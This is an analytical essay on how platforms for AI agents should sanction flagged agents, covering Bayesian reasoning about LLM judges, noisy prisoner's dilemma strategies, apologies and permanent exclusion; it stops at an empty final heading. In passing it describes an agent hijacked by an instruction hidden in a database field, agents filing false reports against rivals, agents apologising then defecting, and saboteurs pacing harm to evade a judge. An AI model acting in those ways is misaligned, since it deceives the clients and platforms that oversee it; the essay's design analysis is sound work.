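# Forgiveness and graduated sanctions in trust protocols between AI agents

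## What a trust protocol between AI agents must decide

AI agents are programs, most now built on large language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some have begun to work for one another. A trust protocol is the set of rules by which these agents, or a platform they share, decide whom to deal with and what to do when an agent's output looks harmful. Guilds, credit bureaus and online marketplaces have long done a similar job for people, but agents trade faster. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging economy in which agents transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". A platform in such an economy cannot wait for a person to investigate each incident, so it must decide most of its response in advance.

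Such platforms already exist. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one in beta on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), agents there post jobs, hire other agents and pay on delivery, and each agent builds its reputation under a single identity. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for trades on the Ethereum blockchain, describes how one such job can run. The client puts the fee in escrow, where neither side can spend it, and the provider submits its work. Only an evaluator, which may be the client, a third party or a piece of software, can then accept or reject the work. The fee goes to the provider if the work is accepted and back to the client if it is rejected.

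Suppose a client agent hires a provider agent to write a script that merges two customer databases. The script works, but it also sends a copy of the merged table to a server that the client does not recognise. The evaluator, a language model acting as judge, flags the output. A flag is a judgment, which may be wrong, that a particular output of an agent was harmful. The client gets its money back, which settles the payment. But the provider has other jobs open and will bid for more, and somebody has to decide whether it may. Crapis and colleagues recommend passing rejections to a separate reputation record, as a negative or neutral signal depending on the reason, and leave it to others to act on the record. Abba Baba's *Dispute Resolution*, the rulebook of a small agent marketplace, lists malicious output among the grounds for a dispute. An agent at fault loses so much of its trust score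 that it effectively drops out of search results, and the rulebook mentions no way for the agent to regain its standing.

### Four causes of one flag

Whether that is fair depends on why the script copied the table.

The judge may have skipped an attachment to the job description showing that the server was the client's own backup machine. The provider then deserves its fee and a clean record, and the judge needs correcting before it makes the same mistake about another provider. Someone may also have deliberately misled the judge. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated platforms where competing agents could report one another, and some agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

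Or the provider may have made an accidental mistake by reusing a template in which a programmer had left a debugging line. The harm is real although nobody intended it. The client should reject the work, and the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it) should hear about the fault and fix it. Until then the agent should not take similar jobs, but its mistake does not warrant punishment. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a quarantine for such cases, as part of a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together. The faulty agent's votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but the episode does not move it closer to heavier sanctions. If the agent is still faulty when the quarantine's time limit expires, it faces the ordinary penalties.

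A third possibility is that someone else compromised the agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a text field of one of the databases, and the agent followed it as if it came from the client. The output is as dangerous as deliberate sabotage, and the agent may repeat it on every job that uses that database, so stopping the agent at once matters more than it does with a stray debugging line. Once the operator has fixed the vulnerability, there is little reason to keep the agent out, except perhaps to make operators more careful.

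Finally, the agent or its operator may intend harm. An operator who sells customer data deserves exclusion and a penalty large enough to make the sale unprofitable. The right response is less obvious when the model is disposed to cause harm and the operator never wanted it to. Ye and Steinhardt finetuned models on bad advice and insecure code, material unrelated to their simulated platforms. These agents broke the platforms' rules much more often than agents finetuned on good advice and secure code, although they were prompted to follow the rules. Such an agent must be excluded, but it would be wrong to punish its operator for intending the harm, and deciding which entity to sanction is a separate difficulty.

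If platforms could see what caused each flag, much of the problem would disappear. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) had people play a repeated game in which each could help or exploit a partner, while a computer reversed one intended move in eight. When players could see what their partner had meant to do, more than two thirds used strategies that ignored the outcome, and cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. Those players knew the intention with certainty, whereas a platform has to guess it from behaviour. Johnson suggests that random-looking errors point to a malfunction and that bias tracking the quality of the content points to an adversary. This seems a reasonable start, but it takes many outputs to apply, and a careful saboteur could add some random-looking errors. Johnson's simulation did not exercise the sanctions, so nobody yet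 knows how well the sorting works. For now, a protocol needs a rule for flags whose cause it does not know.

### The three rules

Let Lₙ be the number of periods for which a platform excludes an agent after its nth flag.

- Permanent exclusion: L₁ is infinite. The platform never readmits the agent.
- Fixed-length suspension: Lₙ = L for every n. The agent sits out the same set time after every flag and then returns with full standing.
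- Escalating penalties, or graduated sanctions: L₁ < L₂ < L₃ and so on. Each further flag costs more than the one before.

Permanent exclusion would stop the database agent from ever working on the platform again, no matter how long its good record. A ten-day suspension would let it return on day eleven, and a second flag next month would bring another ten days. A rule that starts at one day and doubles with each flag would suspend it for one day now, 16 days at the fifth flag and 512 days at the tenth.

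Real proposals mix these rules. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists segregation from high-value dealings, removal for a fixed period, and permanent debarment, and reserves the last for repeat or severe violators. A first flag would therefore rarely lead to permanent exclusion. Johnson's sanctions escalate from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban, and give more weight to graver violations. The pure rules leave out severity, which makes them easier to compare but less realistic as rules for a sensible platform.

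It helps to distinguish leniency, which means tolerating one or more apparent faults before punishing, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after a fault or a punishment. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a 2012 experiment with human players by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, measured both in a game much like the one above, but with intentions hidden. In the versions where errors occurred and cooperation could benefit players, they kept cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, against 13–42% in comparable games without errors. After cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18–33% of the following rounds, against 6–28% without errors. The errors therefore made people much more lenient and, at most, somewhat more forgiving. Some players were lenient but unforgiving, letting one or two defections pass and then never cooperating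 again.

A platform that permanently excludes agents on the third flag is lenient about the first two but never forgives the third. A fixed-length suspension punishes the first flag but always lets the agent return. An escalating rule that starts with a warning is lenient at first, and it forgives at every step except a permanent ban, if it has one.

Sanctions prevent harm in two ways. Deterrence makes harm unprofitable for the agent or its operator, so it works only if one of them foresees the penalty and acts to avoid it. Incapacitation removes the agent's ability to act, whatever its incentives, so locking an account stops a broken script as well as a deliberately harmful agent. Johnson points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may have no record of an earlier sanction. For such agents, a sanction works only as an access control that the platform enforces,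 unless an attentive operator responds in the agent's place. A one-day suspension can deter harm if the lost fees exceed the gain from it, but it incapacitates the agent for only one day. Permanent exclusion incapacitates the agent for good, provided that it cannot return under another name.

### Payoffs and patience

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out when deterrence succeeds. Here, two agents trade work over many rounds. In each round, an agent either cooperates by delivering sound work or defects by delivering work that harms the other for its own gain. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R = 3. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, it gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other gets S = 0.

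In a single round, an agent scores more by defecting whatever the other agent does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because it averages only 2.5 each per round.

Repetition matters because a defection today can cost trade tomorrow. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away δ³, and endless cooperation is therefore worth

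3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

which comes to 30 when δ = 0.9 and to 6 when δ = 0.5. Defecting on a cooperator brings 2 extra points now. A sanction deters if the later points that it takes away, weighted by δ and by the chance that the judge notices, add up to more than that.

δ can represent either patience or the probability of another round. Fudenberg and colleagues used the second reading, with each pair continuing after every round with probability 7/8, for an average of eight rounds. This reading probably suits AI agents better, because it is unclear what impatience would mean for a program, whereas operators often replace their agents. An agent due for retirement next week has little future trade to lose, though its operator may have plenty.

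The game models exclusion imperfectly because it has no move for refusing to trade. Mutual defection, at 1 point a round, can stand in for a broken relationship. But an excluded agent may earn nothing, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, where removal sets every later reward to zero. If so, exclusion of any length hurts the agent more than the same number of rounds of mutual defection.

### What one flag proves

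A platform also has to know how strongly a flag indicates that an agent is harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of agents are harmful, and that the judge flags 1% of honest agents' tasks (the false-positive rate, a) and 20% of harmful agents' tasks (the detection rate, b). Real judges can be worse. The judge in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations agreed with a more expensive judge on only 81–89% of agents.

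Now let 10,000 agents do one task each. Of the 500 harmful agents, the judge flags 100. Of the 9,500 honest ones, it flags 95. The chance that a flagged agent is harmful is therefore 100 out of 195. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0195 ≈ 51%.

So even if the judge wrongly flags only one honest task in a hundred, almost half the agents it flags are honest, because honest agents outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one. If the flagged agents do a second task, the judge again flags 20 of the 100 harmful ones but only about one of the 95 honest ones. An agent flagged on both tasks is therefore about 95% likely to be harmful.

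Tasks completed without a flag are also evidence. A flag multiplies the odds that an agent is harmful by b/a = 20, and a clean task multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. An agent whose first flag comes after ten clean tasks is about 11% likely to be harmful. An agent with two flags separated by ten clean tasks is 71% likely to be harmful. A rule that counts only flags is unfair to busy agents, because an honest agent that completes 100 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

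The starting share of harmful agents matters just as much. If it is 1% instead of 5%, an agent flagged once has a 17% chance of being harmful. If it is 50%, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulated populations, the chance is 95%. Harsh rules will therefore tend to look better in such experiments than on a platform where most agents are honest.

The calculation sorts agents into honest and harmful, but the four causes do not fit exactly into those two groups. An honest agent's accidental mistake counts toward the 1%, even though the judge was right about the output. A compromised agent looks harmful for as long as the compromise lasts.

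A bigger problem with the 95% figure is that it assumes independent errors, meaning that a judge that has wrongly flagged an honest agent once is no more likely to do so again. If the database agent writes to a backup server on every job and the judge misreads this every time, the second flag adds no evidence. The judge catches harmful agents one time in five. If honest agents with one false flag also had a 20% chance of another on the next task, a second flag would leave the probability of harm at 51%, the same as after one flag. If that chance were 50%, the probability of harm would fall to about 30%, because honest agents with one false flag would then be more likely than harmful agents to get a second.

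Asking other judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and differences in model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Both papers tested several judges on the same item. One judge assessing the same agent's habits twice may well do worse.

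*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents judges that mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. If judges also overlook harmful work that they would have produced themselves, an agent that shares its judge's faults could go unflagged for a long time. Its clean tasks would then be weaker evidence of honesty than the factor of 0.81 implies.

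## Forgiving strategies when moves are misread

A platform that acts on flags will sometimes punish agents that meant no harm. Game theorists studied the same problem long before AI agents existed, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with noise, where a player sometimes makes the opposite of the move it intended or misreads its partner's move.

Grim trigger is the least forgiving strategy in this literature. A player using it cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. Without noise, it deters defection well. A defector gains 2 points now but loses 2 in every later round, because it earns 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which is true when δ is at least 1/2. With noise, the first error ends cooperation permanently. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, one of them errs in about 2% of rounds, so cooperation lasts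 about 50 rounds on average. After that, both earn roughly 1 point a round.

Tit-for-tat is milder. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It became famous by winning the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which moves were never misplayed or misread.

### One error between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose that agents A and B both play tit-for-tat, and that A defects by mistake in round 2.

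| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (error) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping every round unless another error occurs. Each alternates between getting 5 and 0, which averages 2.5 per round.

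Another error may end this feud or deepen it. Take a round in which A is due to cooperate and B to defect. If B's move goes wrong, both cooperate and the feud is over. If A's move goes wrong, both defect, and they keep defecting because each copies the other. Only a further error gets them out of mutual defection, and it puts them back into the feud. Every error thus leads either into a feud or out of one, so in the long run the pair spends half its time feuding. It leaves a feud for mutual cooperation as often as for mutual defection, so it spends a quarter of its time in each. Both players end up cooperating in only half of all rounds, and each averages

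(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the general formula for the long-run average payoff between two tit-for-tat players who make occasional errors, (R + S + T + P)/4. The error rate is not in the formula because a lower rate only delays the decline. This is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reports that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. The delay still matters in practice, since two agents that trade eight times and err once in a thousand moves will probably never get into a feud.

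### How much generosity is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates with probability g and otherwise retaliates. A feud then ends as soon as one player forgives a defection.

If g is too high, however, defection starts to pay. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs it R − S = 3. The defection brings no profit as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A player who defects in every round gets 5 when the partner forgives and 1 when it does not. That is no better than steady cooperation as long as 5g + (1 − g) ≤ 3, so g can be at most 1/2. A safe g has to satisfy both conditions:

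g ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

Boerlijst and colleagues also use this value, so their generous player reciprocates two-thirds of defections. In evolutionary simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992, tit-for-tat spread at the expense of defectors, and a generous variant then displaced it.

The formula treats the next round as worth as much as this one. If the next round is worth only δ times as much, retaliation deters less, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3δ). The limit is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where even plain tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

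With g = 1/3 and an error rate of 1%, a generous player cooperates 99% of the time after a cooperative move. After a defection it cooperates 1/3 × 0.99 + 2/3 × 0.01 ≈ 33.7% of the time. The long-run share of cooperation between two such players, x, therefore satisfies

x = 0.99x + 0.337(1 − x),

which gives x ≈ 97%. The average payoff is 3x² + 5x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² ≈ 2.97, against 2.25 for tit-for-tat. The missing 3% of cooperation comes from short chains of retaliation. An erroneous defection provokes another with probability 2/3, which provokes another with probability 2/3, and so on. The chain contains 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections on average, so errors in 1% of moves produce defections in about 3%.

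Raising g to 1/2, which is past the limit, would shorten the chains and lift the average payoff among honest agents from 2.97 to 2.98. It would also let a dishonest partner profit by alternating between defection and cooperation. The alternator gets 5 when it defects and, because its partner forgives half the time, 1.5 on average when it cooperates. It therefore averages 3.25 a round, more than it would get by trading honestly. The generous player's average falls to 2, about a point less than it gets with an honest partner.

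Generosity also works less well when errors are common. If one move in eight goes wrong, two players with g = 1/3 cooperate 75% of the time and get an average payoff of 2.69. Boyd and Mathew (2021), using different payoffs, put the highest safe g at about 0.6 when errors are rare and below 0.4 when they are frequent. The safe limit falls just when honest players need forgiveness most, because a defector has less cooperation to lose if errors are likely to disrupt it anyway.

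### Slips and misperceptions

Other strategies try to repair errors without forgiving at random. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks each player's standing. An unprovoked defection puts a player in bad standing, and cooperating returns it to good standing. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing without losing that standing. The contrite player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not.

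How well these strategies work depends on the kind of error. In a slip, a player defects by mistake and knows it. In a misperception, the two players disagree about what happened. The table shows how play continues after a single error of either kind when both players use the same strategy. Each pair of letters gives A's move and then B's, with C for cooperation and D for defection. The last column starts in the round after A mistook B's cooperation for defection.

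| Strategy | After a slip by A | After a misperception by A |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | DC, DD, DD, DD … | DC, DD, DD, DD … |
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD … | DC, CD, DC, CD … |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | three defections on average, including the slip | two defections on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC | DC, CD, DC, CD … |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC, DD, CC | DC, DD, CC |
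| Tit-for-two-tats | DC, CC | CC |

Contrition repairs an accidental defection in two rounds. If A defects by accident, it knows it was at fault and cooperates while B retaliates once, and then both return to cooperation. If A instead misreads B's cooperation as defection and retaliates, neither player believes it was at fault. A thinks it is answering B's defection, B thinks A defected unprovoked, and they feud just as two tit-for-tat players would.

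Win-stay lose-shift repairs both kinds of error but does badly against defectors. It cooperates every second round against a player who always defects, so the defector alternates between 5 and 1. This averages 3, the same as the payoff for mutual cooperation. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, a population using this strategy can resist invaders only if T + wP < R + wR, where w is the probability of another round. With the payoffs used here, w would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. The strategy does better where the temptation to defect is smaller.

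Tit-for-two-tats tolerates any single error, but an agent that knows the rule can defect every other round without provoking retaliation. It then averages 4 points per round and its partner averages 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) says generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem through randomness, because the exploiter cannot tell which defections will go unpunished. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* proves that a player facing a rule based only on the last few moves always has a best response that depends only on those same moves. Without randomness, then, an agent can exploit a fixed tolerance just by counting its own defections.

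In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generosity, contrition and Pavlov. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Among players who had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. But the noise they studied was errors in carrying out a choice, the kind that contrition can repair, rather than misread moves.

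AI agents will probably often disagree about whether one of them has done something wrong. A provider that leaves a debugging line in a script believes that it has delivered sound work, so the client's complaint looks unprovoked and the provider sees nothing to be contrite about. When a judge misreads a harmless file transfer, the provider is right that it did nothing wrong.

In Boyd and Mathew's strategy, arbitration tit-for-tat, a player who sees an unprovoked defection asks a third party, the arbitrator, whether it really happened. If the arbitrator agrees, the accused goes into bad standing; otherwise, the accuser does. The player in bad standing cooperates while the other retaliates once, and then trade resumes. A mistaken verdict punishes the wrong player for one round, but it doesn't set off repeated retaliation, because both players act on the same verdict.

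The arbitrator still has to be reasonably accurate. Suppose a player gives up c to cooperate and its partner gains b. An accuser who wins saves c in the next round by retaliating, and one who loses forgoes b. If the arbitrator is right with probability q, complaining is worthwhile when qc ≥ (1 − q)b, or q ≥ b/(b + c). For b = 3c the threshold is 75%, the figure Boyd and Mathew report for rare errors. When errors are common, the arbitrator must be right about 80% of the time to keep deliberate defectors out. A coin toss would also produce a shared verdict, but it would not be accurate enough. Under this scheme, players must accept verdicts they believe are false, as evaluators in agent marketplaces already require of providers.

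### What people do when moves go wrong

To find out which of these strategies people choose, Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 volunteers at Harvard play for money in a sequence of anonymous pairings. A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the partner received 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as many, depending on the session. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. The team also ran sessions with error rates of 1/16 and zero, using the multiplier of 4. Players learned of a reversal only when it affected their own move.

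The team inferred strategies by estimating which mixture of 20 candidates made the moves in each person's last four pairings most likely. With errors at 1/8 and the highest benefit, 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats and 12% used a version of it that punishes twice. Another 9% waited for three defections in a row before retaliating. Only 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat, and 23% always defected. Win-stay lose-shift appeared in none of the sessions with this error rate, although theory favours it when the benefit is this high. People seem to find it odd to cooperate right after both sides have defected. They also did not randomise much. Most of their leniency came from counting defections, and many said afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error.

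Tolerating apparent faults is worthwhile only if the cooperation it preserves is valuable enough. Against the mixture of strategies that people actually used in the high-benefit sessions, tit-for-two-tats had an expected score of 29.7, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. With the lowest benefit, the order reversed and constant defection did best. No strategy could sustain cooperation as an equilibrium in that version, so leniency only helped defectors.

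In the high-benefit sessions, the share of lenient strategies rose from 40% without errors to 82% at an error rate of 1/16, then fell to 63% at 1/8. Fudenberg and colleagues found the drop surprising and did not explain it. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated their work in 2016.

AI agents may exploit forgiveness in a way that these volunteers did not. In the high-benefit sessions, a player who opened with a defection and then switched to tit-for-two-tats would have scored 0.2% more than the best strategy that people used. Nobody did this, but the gain was small and the volunteers had only about 90 minutes to learn. An operator who can run thousands of trial trades against a known rule has a better chance of finding such tricks, and the gains may be larger in other settings.

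### Apologies that cost something

A player can also try to end a dispute by apologising. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, simulated populations of 100 players who could agree in advance to cooperate in every round. Players gave up a small part of their payoff to propose an agreement, and had to give compensation if they broke one. They sometimes made moves they didn't intend, so they also broke agreements by accident. After each generation, players tended to copy those with higher payoffs.

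Without apologies, vengeful strategies spread. The most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once a partner's move broke one. Players still cooperated more than they did without agreements, but one accident was enough to ruin a partnership.

The modellers then let a player who had defected apologise by paying its partner, who would forgive it and continue the agreement. If cooperating costs 1 point per round and an apology costs half a point, a player can defect and apologise in every round and still save half a point each time. Players who did this took over the population, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had sustained. Once an apology cost more than cooperating, honest players who apologised for their accidental defections did best. They did particularly well when it also cost less than the 4 points of compensation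 for a broken agreement. In the main version, with errors in 10% of moves, revenge became the better strategy again when an apology cost about 7 points.

When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues let players choose how large an apology to offer and the smallest they would accept, players who demanded more than they offered did worse.

Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, applied these results to autonomous software agents. Their model implies that simple agents that trade under agreements but cannot apologise should be very strict with offenders. Users would then have to keep settling disputes between their agents, which defeats the purpose of delegating. An automatic, costly apology would spare users most of this work.

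Under the model, refunding the database agent's fee may not be enough. If the operator sold the customer table for more than the fee, it still profits after the refund and can do the same to the next client. The payment has to exceed what the operator gained from the harm, and a platform often won't know that amount. Players in the model also know when they have defected, so it does not cover the provider who sees nothing wrong with its script.

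*When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a 2018 paper on the evolution of guilt, notes that an apology can be credible without a payment if nobody can fake it. For software, a repair that the client can check for itself might come close. A polite message is easier to fake. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues found in *From Apology to Action* (2026) that language-model agents sometimes apologise and then defect anyway.

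### From two players to a platform

All these strategies are for two players and punish defection with defection. The punished player keeps making moves, so it can show good faith by cooperating while its partner retaliates. An agent that a platform has excluded makes no moves, so it cannot show contrition this way, and the platform learns nothing new about it while it is away. Readmission then has to depend on something else, such as elapsed time or proof of a repair.

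Exclusion also affects many more agents than retaliation does. Suppose a provider does one job per period for each of 40 clients, and one client wrongly concludes that the provider has cheated. If the two agents play generous tit-for-tat, the misunderstanding leads to about two defections between them and doesn't affect the other 39 clients. If the platform suspends the provider for one period, all 40 clients lose a job. A platform therefore has reason to be more careful than a lone client before acting on an accusation.

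Other differences favour the platform. An excluded agent cannot retaliate against the platform, so a false flag excludes the agent for the length of the sanction but does not start a feud. Much of the case for generosity between two players is that it stops feuds, and that reason does not apply here. A platform can also stop a harmful agent sooner by pooling clients' reports. If each of the 40 clients separately tolerates a first defection, the agent can cheat all of them once, whereas a platform with a shared record can stop it after the first few.

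The limit on generosity carries over, and it is stricter than it looks because undetected defections count toward it too. The formula assumes that the partner sees every defection and chooses to let some pass. A judge that catches only 20% of harmful tasks lets 80% pass, far above the safe limit of one third. A harmful agent loses 3 points for each round of trade it misses, but at that detection rate the expected loss from a one-round penalty is only 0.6 points, against a gain of 2. To cancel the gain, the agent would have to lose at least 10 points per flag, which means more than three rounds without trade even if it values later rounds as highly as the present one.

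## The case for permanent exclusion

Permanent exclusion easily meets the requirement of 10 points per flag. An agent that earns 3 points a round and has a discount factor of 0.9 loses 27 points when a platform shuts it out for good. No suspension can make it lose more, because permanent exclusion already ends all its future trade on the platform. It can therefore outweigh larger temptations than any other form of exclusion. The platform can also set this penalty without estimating what an operator could earn by selling a customer table.

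The threat of expulsion deters only if the group will carry it out, and expelling a productive member also hurts those who stay. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) illustrates this with a parable in which a tribe expels a man named Uurguu for skipping the communal hunt, despite his argument that everyone will eat more meat tomorrow if they let him stay.

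In their model, each round begins with a vote in which any single member can expel any other. The remaining members then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperator raises the output that all of them share, so the group normally loses by expelling one. Members cooperate, and they expel defectors and anyone who fails to vote against a defector. In the last round everyone defects because no punishment can follow, so the group loses nothing by expelling a member before it. The threat to expel someone from the last round is therefore credible. If a member loses more by being excluded than it gains by defecting, and players are patient enough, this threat keeps members cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without expulsion, a known last round would prevent cooperation from the beginning. This is a point in favour of exclusion on platforms where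 agents have fixed retirement dates.

This is a weak argument for permanence, though. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, outcasts return after one round, which is enough to deter defection because everyone sees every offence. They note that irrevocable expulsion would work much the same way. Longer exclusion becomes necessary when a judge misses most offences. In the experiment in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, human participants shunned those who had behaved selfishly. The people they shunned responded by cooperating afterwards, which benefits a group only if it lets them back in.

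Expulsion can also enforce bad customs. In one of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples, six players follow a harmful custom for fear of expulsion and earn 125 each, instead of the 200 each they would have earned without the threat. Where members compete, expelling a rival usually benefits the rest, so the difficulty is preventing expulsion without cause. Agents that bid for the same jobs compete in this way, which is a reason not to let them decide whom to exclude.

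### Removing agents that threats do not reach

A broken script does not respond to threats, and a model with harmful dispositions may not either. *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation* (Shavell, 2014) shows that removing offenders can be worthwhile even when it deters nobody. People in the model live for two periods and can commit one crime in each. In its numerical example, a crime brings the offender 10 and does 100 of harm, a net loss of 90. Each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5. If the police catch fewer than 20% of offenders, even a two-period sentence deters no one. But imprisoning a young offender for both periods prevents a second crime, which saves 90 at a cost of 50, however few offenders the police catch.

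Shavell assumes that the police never catch an innocent person, whereas a platform has to allow for false flags. Suppose each task done by a harmful agent causes damage H and each task done by an honest agent creates value V. With the error rates used earlier, the odds that an agent flagged on its first task is harmful are 100 to 95, so excluding it is worthwhile if H is more than 0.95V. If the first flag comes after ten clean tasks, the odds are only about 1 to 8, and H has to exceed about 8V.

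The same comparison provides probably the best argument for permanence. Unless somebody repairs an excluded agent, it is as likely to be harmful when a ten-day suspension ends as it was when the suspension began, so if exclusion was worthwhile then, it still is. Strictly, this justifies keeping the agent out only until something about it changes, and a verified repair would count.

H is very large when the harm is irreversible. Neither a refund nor a later sanction can recover a leaked customer table. If H is 1,000V, the platform should exclude any agent with even a 0.1% chance of being harmful. But it should then also exclude agents that no judge has ever flagged. If 5% of newcomers are harmful, the platform loses by admitting them once H exceeds 19V. It has to vet agents before they start work that dangerous, because excluding them after a flag is too late to prevent the harm.

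Shavell also mentions the economist Isaac Ehrlich's objection that new car thieves may replace imprisoned ones as long as people want stolen cars. Software agents are even easier to replace, and excluding one prevents little harm if its operator can register another the same day.

### Leaving no dormant access

A suspended agent still has an account and may have permissions on many connected services. An attacker who takes over the account can wait for the suspension to end or look for a service that was never notified of it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, argues that an organisation should remove an agent completely when it retires the agent or suspects that someone has compromised it. Besides cancelling the agent's current credentials, the organisation should delete its identity, and every connected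 system should delete the agent's permissions, so that an attacker has nothing left to use.

Permanent exclusion is also simple to administer. The platform needs only a list of excluded agents, and never has to schedule a return or judge whether an agent has improved.

South's argument, however, is about access rather than whom to forgive. After an attack, an operator could delete the compromised agent, fix the vulnerability and register a replacement without leaving dormant access. The platform should also keep the old agent's history when it deletes the permissions. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies large populations in which players know only their current partner's past actions. If these players can erase their records, cooperation is impossible in any strict equilibrium, meaning one where every player would do worse by deviating.

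### How many honest agents it removes

*The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1987) finds that, under the best system, courts with perfect information would never impose costly sanctions, because the threat alone would deter everyone worth punishing. Courts with imperfect information do impose them. A platform would also have imperfect information, so it would impose them too, often on honest agents.

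With the running example's judge, which flags 1% of honest tasks and 20% of harmful ones, a one-flag rule removes 63% of honest agents within 100 tasks. If the platform waits for a third flag, the share falls to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ − 100(0.01)(0.99⁹⁹) − 4,950(0.01²)(0.99⁹⁸) ≈ 8%.

The price of waiting is that a harmful agent completes 15 tasks on average before its removal, instead of five.

The improvement does not last. An honest agent that completes 1,000 tasks receives about ten false flags, so the three-flag rule removes 99.7% of such agents. Any rule that counts flags without expiry eventually excludes almost every agent that keeps working. A higher threshold delays this, but it also gives harmful agents proportionally more time. The last row of the table shows a rule under which old flags expire.

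| Permanent exclusion after | Honest agents removed within 100 tasks | Honest agents removed within 1,000 tasks | Average tasks by a harmful agent before removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 63% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 3 flags | 8% | 99.7% | 15 |
| 16 flags | almost none | just under 5% | 80 |
| 3 flags within 30 tasks | about 2% | about a quarter | about 15 |

Letting flags expire helps because harmful agents collect them quickly and honest ones slowly. But a careful saboteur can also collect flags slowly by sabotaging less often. An agent that sabotages one job in ten draws a flag on 2.9% of its tasks. It does about ten harmful jobs before removal under the lifetime three-flag rule, and about 28 under the expiring rule. Expiry also does not protect an honest agent if the judge misreads its backup server every time, because that agent gets three flags in three tasks.

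### Thresholds in large populations

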